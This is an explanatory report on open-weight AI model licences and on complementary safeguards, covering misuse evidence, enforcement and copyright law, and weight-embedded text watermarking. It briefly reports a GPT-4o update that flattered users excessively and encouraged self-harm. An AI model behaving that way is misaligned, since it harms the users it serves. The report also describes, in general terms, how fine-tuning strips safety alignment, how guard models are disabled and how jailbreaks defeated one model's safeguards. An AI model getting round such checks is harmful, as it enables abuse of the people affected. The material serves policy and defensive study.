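# Watermarking, safety alignment and deployment safeguards as complements to open-weight model licences

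## What is an open-weight model, and how is it misused?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what the model outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they capture what the model has learned. Meta's Llama, Google DeepMind's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known open-weight models that produce text, while Stable Diffusion and Flux produce images.

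Developers who publish weights often attach a licence, and some licences contain use restrictions, which forbid purposes such as fraud or harassment. But a developer cannot see what people do with their copies or stop them. Researchers and policymakers have therefore looked for measures to complement the licence. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated content that a detector can find. Safety alignment is training that makes a model decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Deployment safeguards are the filters, contracts and checks that companies add where they distribute a model or run it for others. How effective any of these measures is depends on what a person with a copy of the weights can do.

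### What people can do with a copy

Platforms such as Hugging Face, known as hosts, store model files and offer them for download. A user loads the file into a program on their own or a rented machine, and the model then works without any connection to its developer. Small models run on a laptop, while the largest need many specialised chips.

The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants better pictures of livestock and trains an image model on photographs of cows. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on that shifts the model's output. Whoever makes an altered model or an add-on can upload it, and others can alter it again.

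With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send their requests over the internet, so every request passes through a system that the developer can monitor, filter or shut down.

People have good reasons to prefer open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A firm can run the model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for the computing, and build on a base that the provider cannot alter or discontinue. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights. These benefits and the risks have the same origin, which is that the provider cannot withdraw the model from anyone, including fraudsters.

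### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the risks of open-weight release are hard to manage. Four facts in the paper are relevant to every measure that might supplement a licence.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Taking down the developer's own page slows the spread, but some people who already have the file repost it. Among Hugging Face repositories linked to the removal of safeguards,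 *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed re-uploads. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of misuse as a shared international interest.

No one can monitor all use of an open-weight model from one place, because people can run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse in the traffic and close accounts. A model run on someone else's machine gives the developer no traffic to inspect. This hampers researchers as much as enforcers, so all figures on misuse come from indirect evidence such as download counts and seized or reported images.

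Developers commonly screen a model's inputs and outputs with a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks harmful material. They can publish one alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but a user who controls the machine it runs on can disable it with almost no effort.

Changing a model's weights can weaken the safeguards in them. Some users do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more willing to produce harmful output. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can hope only to make the work "sufficiently onerous". Release makes recall, central monitoring and compulsory filtering impossible, but engineers may still be able to increase the effort needed to remove safeguards from the weights.

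### The record of misuse

The clearest evidence of misuse concerns images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) places the turning point in 2021 and 2022, when open diffusion models arrived. These are image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture. People could already make explicit fakes, for instance by face-swapping, but the new models let people with no technical skill make them.

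The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has monitored AI-generated material since 2023. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports a 14% rise from 2024. Video accounts for the growth, as analysts found 13 videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. If the totals cover the same kinds of material in both years, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF handles.

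The IWF does not break its counts down by model, so they cannot be used to work out how much of this material comes from open-weight models. Its analysts do, however, report that open-source systems, meaning ones that people can download and customise, "remain the tool of choice" for offenders. On one dark-web forum in December 2025 they found 202 custom models, some of which imitated the likenesses of known victims. They also saw forum members warn each other against cloud services, for fear that a company would keep records and trace them. This suggests that central monitoring deters at least some offenders, and that they choose open models because nobody monitors their use. But people on such forums care about anonymity more than most, and offenders elsewhere may behave differently. Casper and colleagues also call modified open-weight models the most common tools for this purpose, but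 their finding is not independent because they rely partly on earlier IWF work.

Report Remove is a British service through which under-18s report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The count includes ordinary image editing. Some of the increase may also come from growing use of the option to mark an image as fake, which the service introduced in 2025.

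For adults, the best measurement is of the supply of models that make deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic depictions of identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Almost all were made to produce photorealistic pictures of one real person. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Of the 2,083 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that the researchers studied more closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects did not have to be famous. More than a thousand of the "Celebrity" variants also had an Instagram tag, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 followers. Some makers reported needing only 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer to make a variant.

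These numbers do not measure how many abusive images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated none themselves, for ethical reasons, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy", though makers have reason to hide their purposes when a site forbids sexual depictions of real people. The numbers may also understate the abuse, because a single downloaded model can generate any number of images and the count excludes models shared privately.

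The evidence on text models is thinner, and most of it shows the opportunity for crime more than crime itself. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identifies 11,598 "uncensored" text models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Downloads varied widely, and the tenth most popular model had over 2.5 million. These counts can't be used to infer motive, because they include anyone who downloads a model, whether a fraudster or a novelist tired of refusals.

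The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for exposed computers that ran open models through a popular program called Ollama. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,000 in 130 countries, and that owners had set up nearly half of them to execute code or connect to other systems. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters story by Vicens on the same research, adds that in hundreds of cases someone had removed the model's guardrails. The potentially illicit uses that the researchers identified include scams, hacking, harassment and theft of personal data, according to Carrier Management (2026). The scan shows what people had set the machines up to do, but it cannot measure how many victims there were.

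The largest current worry is hacking, where the record of misuse differs from the warnings. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete working attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, but a US government assessment they cite also rated GLM-5.3's cyber capability highly.

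However, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert used this to question calls for a ban on open models. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it is not strong evidence of safety, because a month is short and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no log with its developer. For now, GLM-5.3 is an example of risk rather than recorded misuse.

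### Where a safeguard can sit

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* groups the available measures by where they act, into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural measures.

Model-based measures are part of the weights, so every copy has them and a user must change the model to remove them. They include safety alignment and marks in the weights that help investigators trace a model's origin. They also include data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

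AISI uses "scaffolding" to mean everything around the model, such as guard models, monitoring tools and the separate code that adds a watermark or provenance label to each output. Users can trivially disable all of it. AISI still recommends it because it prevents accidents, hinders unsophisticated abusers and gives honest developers safeguards to build into their products.

Procedural measures are steps that organisations take, such as auditing models with full access to the weights, releasing them in stages, checking who their customers are, withdrawing faulty models and deciding not to publish dangerous ones. AISI does not list licences, but they and their related contracts fit most naturally in this group because they influence what people do without changing the software.

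Watermarks and deployment safeguards each fall into more than one category of the scheme. A watermark added by separate code during generation is scaffolding, and a user can leave that code out. A watermark embedded in the weights also labels content, but it is meant to be as persistent as a model-based measure. Among deployment safeguards, a host's filter is scaffolding and its terms of service are procedure. Both bind only those who use the host.

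AISI's technical staff rate data filtering and full-access audits as two of the most important measures, but call their ratings best guesses. Their caution is justified, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a key evidence gap in how well technical measures work in practice against the misuse of open-weight models.

### Four users

Whether a measure works depends on who holds the copy, and four kinds of user cover most of the cases.

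*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) identifies lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the attractions of open-weight models. A law-abiding firm that wants these benefits reads the licence and intends to comply. But it may weaken the model's safety alignment without noticing when it fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.

The careless developer means no harm either, but does not read the licence or test the result. Maor observes that many organisations adopt these models without addressing the risks. Some of the exposed machines in SentinelOne's scan probably belong to such developers, and outsiders could take over these machines for spam or phishing.

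The low-skilled misuser intends harm but uses whatever tools are at hand. This person will not retrain a model, and a refusal or a default filter may be enough to stop them if no easier tool is readily available.

A skilled, determined misuser can retrain a model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. A licence will not deter this person, and scaffolding will not delay them. Even a few such people can enable widespread misuse, because they can publish their modified models. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded all 34,439 "Celebrity" variants, and one account had uploaded 975. A low-skilled misuser can therefore use any modified model that a skilled one has published, unless a host takes it down.

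## What can a licence do against misuse?

A use restriction has no technical effect on a model. It prevents harm only if people choose to comply, or if the developer can act against those who do not. Developers have been writing such restrictions into model licences since 2022, but most popular open-weight models still have none.

### From BLOOM to company licences

Unlike standard open-source software licences such as MIT and Apache, Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) limit what people may use the licensed material for. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, trace the idea to 2018. Until then, a researcher who worried about misuse often had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions and not releasing it. Several of the paper's authors belong to the initiative that promotes RAILs.

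Two releases in 2022 made the licences popular. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published its language model BLOOM under a licence called OpenRAIL, and the makers of Stable Diffusion used a similar one. The "open" in the name means anyone may use, change and share the model as long as they respect the restrictions and pass them on. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023) quotes the requirement that whoever distributes a version must include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" of their own terms. In theory, the restrictions therefore apply to every later copy and modified version.

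The restrictions are short and broad. BLOOM's licence forbids use of the model "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Companies soon wrote their own versions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, refers to an acceptable use policy that forbids users to "promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals". Google has a comparable policy for Gemma. Some company licences also protect commercial interests. Llama 2's requires a separate agreement with any company whose products have more than 700 million monthly users.

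McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from the main licences into 22 types. Almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most covered privacy. Fewer mentioned medical advice or military use. A follow-up paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), found that many of the licences share wording as well as topics.

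Some developers have dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back again. The 2025 paper attributes such changes to uncertainty about clauses that lack standard wording and no court has tested.

### How many models have restrictions?

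The best recent count of model licences is in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 (61.4%) have permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 106 (21.2%) have an acceptable use policy. For 89 of those, the policy is part of a custom licence such as Llama's. The other 17 are Gemma models, whose policy is a separate document. Seventy-five models have no explicit licence.

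Three earlier counts covered all models on Hugging Face that had a licence label. One is in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of what happens to licences when people build on a model.

| Count | Date | Models counted | Permissive or open-source | With use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | January 2024 | 174,163 | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) | 26% |
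| Jewitt and colleagues | April 2025 | 605,367 | 62.8% | 19.0% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 2025 | almost 650,000 | 61.5% | 12.1% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | 61.4% | 21.2% |

The researchers classified licences differently, which probably explains why the two 2025 counts disagree about the share with restrictions. The figures still suggest that this share has fallen after growing early on. RAILs rose from 1% of licensed models in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, and the Llama 2 licence added another 2%. By 2025 the restricted share in McDuff and colleagues' count had halved, although the number of such models had grown from about 45,000 to nearly 80,000. Their 2025 paper describes this as increasing adoption, which is true only of the number.

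A permissive licence omits restrictions and can also defeat a policy that the developer publishes elsewhere. Chae and colleagues use Apache 2.0 to explain why. The licence grants broad, unconditional rights, does not require users to accept anything, and gives a complete list of conditions for sharing the work. Nothing in it therefore makes a list of forbidden uses on the developer's website binding. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the top 500, but the models have permissive licences and their documentation does not mention the policy.

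For most popular models, then, the developer has no restriction to enforce. Someone who wants to avoid restrictions can pick one of these models, so a strict licence on one model may only lead a careful misuser to choose another.

### What enforcement requires

To enforce a licence restriction, the developer has to detect the forbidden use, identify the user, show that the terms bind that user, and obtain a remedy.

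Licence breaches are difficult to detect without central monitoring, and use restrictions are harder to police than ordinary software terms. Companies already scan code automatically to find open-source components, and a similar scan could find a restricted model inside a product. But as McDuff and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, it would not reveal what people do with the product. The breach usually lies in the user's purpose, and a phishing email can look exactly like an innocent one. A watermark that survives long enough might help to link harmful content to a model.

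Some misuse is easy to find, however, such as the openly tagged deepfake models on Civitai. Henderson and Lemley (2024) observe in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that almost all licences for open image generators contain terms that would rule out non-consensual intimate images. Many people have made such images anyway, and no developer has sued them, so the difficulty of detecting misuse cannot be the only obstacle to enforcement.

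To identify the user, a developer has to trace an account name or an image to a person whom a court can reach, and that person may live in another country. Companies with closed models rarely face this problem. In January 2024 OpenAI learned that a user had built a bot with its model that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, and talked to voters. OpenAI banned the user's account and did not have to go to court.

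The developer must then show that the user is bound by the terms. Someone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official page has to click to accept the licence, and US courts generally enforce such agreements if the user had reasonable notice of the terms. Courts are more sceptical of terms behind a link that users don't have to open. Many people never see the official page. Henderson and Lemley note that users regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and that at least one website let visitors use Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the licence does not bind someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy without terms or who merely receives the model's output.

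Copyright could fill this gap. If the developer owns a copyright in the weights, anyone who copies them needs permission, whether or not they have seen the licence. This is why lawyers care so much about whether copyright covers weights at all.

The last requirement is a remedy. A court can order the user to stop or to pay damages. Under US law, a developer can sue for copyright infringement only if the user breaches a condition tied directly to the copyright permission. Contract law covers any other promise in the licence, and it mainly compensates the parties to the contract. When someone uses a model to harass a stranger, the stranger is harmed, and the developer may struggle to show any loss. An order to stop is also of limited use against a person who still has the model file.

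In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. They knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term by the end of 2024.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world and lawyers might take the worst cases for free. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the legal case is weak. But a developer also has little to gain from suing a harasser, and a public trial would connect its product with the abuse. The absence of lawsuits therefore does not prove that the terms are unenforceable.

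### Does copyright protect weights?

Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, at least in the United States, mainly because it requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an image generator to someone who instructs a commissioned artist, because the person has an idea but the machine determines how it is carried out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights, and no engineer chooses the value of any particular one.

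They add that weights are functional, since weights are in effect instructions for turning an input into an output. US copyright does not cover a procedure or a method of operation.

Ordinary software also consists of functional numbers when it runs, yet US courts treat copying a program's machine code as infringement, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because they have no human-written original, whereas machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how much creativity a court sees in the design of the training. A developer that had shaped its model's behaviour in great detail would have a better case for copyright than one that had trained on whatever it could collect.

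Developers have other arguments, which Henderson and Lemley consider weaker still. One is that the weights are a compilation of the training data, but developers own little of that data, and copying everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. A developer could also train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, then claim that every copy of the model contains a copy of the text. That argument would help the writers and artists who are suing AI companies on the same theory. Copyright probably protects the program that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to another one.

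If copyright fails, the developer can still turn to contract law, but this is also uncertain because federal copyright law overrides (pre-empts) state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an influential appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not pre-empted, and many courts have followed it. More recently, courts in some parts of the country have become less willing to enforce contracts that give companies copyright-like control over things copyright does not protect. Terms that forbid copying or competition are most at risk. A ban on harassment is more likely to be enforceable because it restricts conduct rather than copying, and Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow responsible-use terms may be enforceable.

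Few courts have considered whether a developer has rights in its own weights, and the clearest ruling comes from China. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports a decision of 31 March 2025 in a case between Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Yiruike. Douyin had trained a model that turns photographs into cartoon characters. Yiruike's camera app later offered a similar effect, and the court found that the two models were nearly identical in structure and in part of their data. It ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law, but not under copyright law. In September 2025 China's Supreme People's Court included a case on model weights in a list of examples meant to guide other courts, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

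The Beijing ruling gives developers a way to stop rivals from copying their models, but it offers little against misuse. The court protected Douyin's investment from a competitor that had copied its model, but someone who uses a model for fraud or harassment does not compete with its developer. The case also did not involve a licence with use restrictions.

Two better-known European cases instead concern whether weights infringe other people's copyright. The UK High Court rejected Getty Images' claim of secondary infringement over the distribution of Stable Diffusion (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In July 2026, however, a Munich court held that a model that had memorised songs itself contained unlawful copies of them, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Neither ruling establishes that a developer owns its weights. The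 Munich reasoning might help a developer whose model had memorised the developer's own text, but few companies would want to rely on it, because it would also expose them to claims from other copyright holders.

### Restrictions that disappear along the way

OpenRAIL and many later licences rely on each user to pass the restrictions on. Jewitt and colleagues tested whether this happens when people build a model into an application. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for Python programs that mention them. They analysed the code to keep only programs that run a model rather than just name it in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 different models. They compared each model's licence with the licences in the project.

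Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the model's licence by the researchers' rules. In 84.9% of these violations, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence, usually one with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project with the same type of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends on how one reads the duty to pass restrictions on. Jewitt and colleagues count a violation when an application omits the model's original terms, because AI licences commonly require applications to include them, even when the application's own code has another licence. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, which do not cover these requirements, only 3.2% and 1.1% of the same links were violations. A program that uses a model often does not contain the weights, and instead downloads them from Hugging Face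 when it runs. An MIT licence on the program's code does not change the licence on the weights, and the user may still have to accept the original terms to download them. A court might read the duty more narrowly when a project does not distribute the weights.

The problem is clearer when people publish modified models, because these contain the original weights or depend on them directly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive between a model and its descendants. The study ordered licences so that earlier ones tend to be replaced by later ones, and seven of the first eight were restrictive licences from the Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL families. Someone who finds a modified Llama model with an MIT label may reasonably believe that no use restrictions apply.

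Most of this looks like carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that programmers treat a model like any other software component and choose a permissive licence out of habit. They estimate that 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects could be resolved if the project chose a different licence. They have also built a prototype that finds such conflicts automatically. It would restore notice of the restrictions for people willing to follow them, but would not detect anyone who breaks them.

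### Are use restrictions worth having?

Cui and Araujo (2024), in *Rethinking use-restricted open-source licenses for regulating abuse of generative models*, argue that use restrictions are a poor way to control open models. They accept that restrictions are useful when people reach a model through a server, because the company running the server can refuse to serve anyone who breaks them, but they see no comparable means of enforcement for open models. They also worry that restrictions encourage token ethics, in which a developer attaches a list of forbidden uses to look responsible. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on watermarking and alignment instead.

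OpenAI could ban the developer behind the Dean Phillips imitation because the model ran on its servers, while Meta could not keep up with copies of Llama once people had downloaded the weights. But the two cases overlap, because people often find or run open models through a host. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models that imitated or mocked China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff publicly justified the removal by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. A licence can therefore give a host grounds to act even when the developer could do nothing alone. The example also shows a danger, since broad restrictions can justify removing political satire as well as abuse.

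The charge of token ethics also has some support. Mitchell, a lawyer, asks in the subtitle of his critique whether developers want to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it". Henderson and Lemley found that developers forbid people to rely on their models for unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice, yet the models readily answer such requests. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could harm equity and rights in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, Meta pointed to its guides for developers and to Llama 2's acceptable use policy.

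None of this shows that developers would do more to prevent misuse if they had no licence to cite. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, answered the same agency by describing how it filters training data and fine-tunes its models for safety, and mentioned its licences only as a further measure. More seriously, a licence might reassure a developer enough to release a model that it would otherwise have kept private. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released projects under RAILs, and a common theme was the conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about how it would be used. If the licence persuaded them to release their work without reducing the risk, it made misuse more likely. Four interviews are too few to show how often this happens.

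Defenders of use restrictions reply that a licence can influence people who will never face a lawsuit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published the argument that a standard open-source licence is a message to users to do whatever they want, while a restricted one is a statement of shared responsibility for what happens next. Chae and colleagues likewise think acceptable use policies can set expectations in a community even where nobody can enforce the policies.

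Developers do seem to have formed such a norm among themselves, since their lists of forbidden uses have become so similar. This matters because private companies have no obvious authority to decide what others may do. Chae and colleagues cite the researcher Kevin Klyman's view that such restrictions are legitimate only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. Harassment and fraud meet the last condition more easily than, say, political campaigning.

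The evidence that restrictions influence users is much weaker. Stable Diffusion had use restrictions from the beginning, and people still built thousands of deepfake models on it. They might have built even more under an MIT licence, but nobody has compared rates of misuse for models with and without restrictions. Chae and colleagues list such a comparison as future work.

Another reply is that licences bind the users who have most to lose. McDuff and colleagues argue that restrictions deter companies even without lawsuits, because companies employ lawyers to make sure they comply with the terms they accept. This is plausible, because a company is easy to identify, can pay damages, and probably accepted the licence on the official page, which makes most of the obstacles to enforcement smaller. However, the claim is based on how companies generally behave, not on measurements of what they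 do with restricted models.

A licence also does little against companies whose business is abuse. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual intimate images. The case shows that such businesses can be found and taken to court. But the city, not the developers whose licences forbade the images, brought the case, and it sued under a California law against unlawful business practices. Henderson and Lemley argue that, because private enforcement is weak, legislators should decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit them by statute. A statute does not depend on copyright or on a user's agreement, and public authorities can enforce it on behalf of victims. They would still have to detect the misuse and find the person responsible.

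McDuff and colleagues (2025) accept that enforcement is weak and propose ways to strengthen it. Tools for tracking which licences people adopt already work fairly well, but tools for tracking whether people comply with them are "severely lacking". They suggest public forums for reporting violations, as well as watermarks and fingerprints that would link content or a modified model to its source. These measures would make violations easier to detect if they worked, but they would not prove that a user had agreed to the terms or settle whether anyone owns the weights.

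This reply also narrows the disagreement with Cui and Araujo, since both sides want better watermarks. A watermark can show that content came from a particular model, but forbidding a use requires something else, such as a licence. A developer can add restrictions at little cost and still invest in technical safeguards. The main risk is that developers or policymakers treat the restrictions as a substitute for them.

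## How can a watermark be built into a model's weights?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Most text watermarks work inside the sampler, but the developer of an open-weight model has to get the same effect from the weights alone.

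### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that many later watermarks build on. Before each token, the sampler uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a share *g* being green. It adds a fixed bonus *d* to the score of every green token and then picks a token as usual. The text ends up with more green tokens than chance would produce, but readers don't notice any favoured words because the division changes from one token to the next.

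A bonus of 2, a common setting, multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. The scheme uses a bonus rather than a ban on red tokens because sometimes only one token makes sense. After "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", and a ban would force the model to write something else whenever "Obama" was red. With a bonus, the model still picks near-certain tokens, and the mark builds up where several tokens would do equally well. The drawback is that predictable text, such as computer code or a famous quotation, carries little of the mark.

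To check a text, someone with the key recreates the divisions and counts the green tokens. They do not need the model. If *G* of the text's *T* tokens are green, the test is:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The fraction divides the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give by the standard deviation, the usual size of random variation in that number.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 80 green tokens. Unmarked text would have about 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so the excess of 30 gives a z of about 4.9. An exact calculation puts the chance of unmarked text having at least 80 green tokens at about one in 450,000. The normal curve gives about one in two million because it underestimates the probability this far above the average. A platform that checked ten million unmarked passages of this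 length, and flagged every passage with at least 80 green tokens, would therefore wrongly flag about 22. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a lower cut-off, z above 4, for which they give a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

The calculation holds no matter who wrote the text, because a person who does not know the key has no reason to prefer green tokens. But it assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. A phrase that appears ten times gets the same colours each time, so a repetitive human text could look watermarked by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

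In a test on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with half the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token passages at the z cut-off of 4. Most passages it missed were predictable text, typically human writing that the model had reproduced from its training data.

A watermark added during sampling does not work for an open-weight model, because the user chooses the sampler. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with the weights can sample from the model's own probabilities, without the watermark's bonus. Users may also do this unintentionally, because many programs that run open models do not include a watermark. A weight-embedded watermark changes the probabilities themselves, so ordinary sampling produces marked text.

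### Training a model to imitate marked text

One way to put a watermark in a model's weights is to train the model to imitate a watermarked one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) call this watermark distillation in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. The teacher is an ordinary model with a watermarking sampler. The student starts as a copy of the same model and learns to behave like the teacher without that sampler.

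In the first version of the method, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Take any ordinary text. At each position *t*, let q be the teacher's probabilities after the green bonus and p the student's probabilities. Training reduces the total difference between them:

loss = Σ KL(q ‖ p), summed over all positions, where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(k) log(q(k) / p(k)), summed over all tokens k

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when teacher and student agree about every token and grows as they disagree.

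In the second version, the teacher writes a large number of marked texts, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text:

loss = −Σ log p(x), summed over all positions, where x is the token that the teacher wrote there

The loss falls as the student gives higher probability to the teacher's choices. This version needs only the teacher's text, so the student can be a different kind of model. An outsider could also use that text to copy another developer's mark, which affects what a mark can prove.

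In both versions the student has no access to the key. It has to learn from examples which tokens to favour after which others, and a more complex rule is much harder to learn. The strength of the watermark can be measured by a p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. When the green list depended only on the previous token, the typical output had a p-value of 7 in a billion for a student trained the first way and 8 in ten million for one trained the second way. When the list depended on the two previous tokens, the p-value was 0.1 for both, which is far too weak as evidence to accuse anyone. With five times as much training of the first kind, it fell to 0.012.

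Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, and trained each student on about 164 million tokens. For the second version, the teacher first had to generate 640,000 texts. This is a modest amount of work for a company that can train a language model, but more than any of the later methods require.

Watermarking raised the text's perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it. Lower values usually mean more fluent writing. Unmarked text from Llama 2 7B scored 11.8. With a one-token rule and a bonus of 2, two students scored 17.6 and 19.2. The teacher itself scored 16.5, so most of the increase came from the strong bonus rather than the distillation. Halving the bonus lowered the first student's score to 13.1 but made the mark much weaker, with a typical p-value of 0.007.

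A watermark distilled into a model's weights works with the original detector, which needs only the key and has a known false positive rate. The mark also survives changes to the sampler's settings, and it became stronger when Gu and colleagues made the sampling less random, as many users do. But it does not survive much further fine-tuning on ordinary text.

### Adding secret noise to the weights

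*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a watermark without further training. The developer draws a random number from a normal distribution for each weight in part of a single layer and adds it to that weight. These numbers are the secret key. They are small enough that the model works about as well as before, but they make some texts slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.

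The detector asks whether a text fits the noise. For any text, one can calculate the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely, known as the gradient. If the noisy model wrote the text, the gradient should point slightly towards the noise, because the noise is what made those particular words more likely. The test measures how well the two line up:

z = (n · v) / (s |v|)

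Here *n* is the list of noise values, *s* their standard deviation, *v* the gradient and |*v*| its length. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

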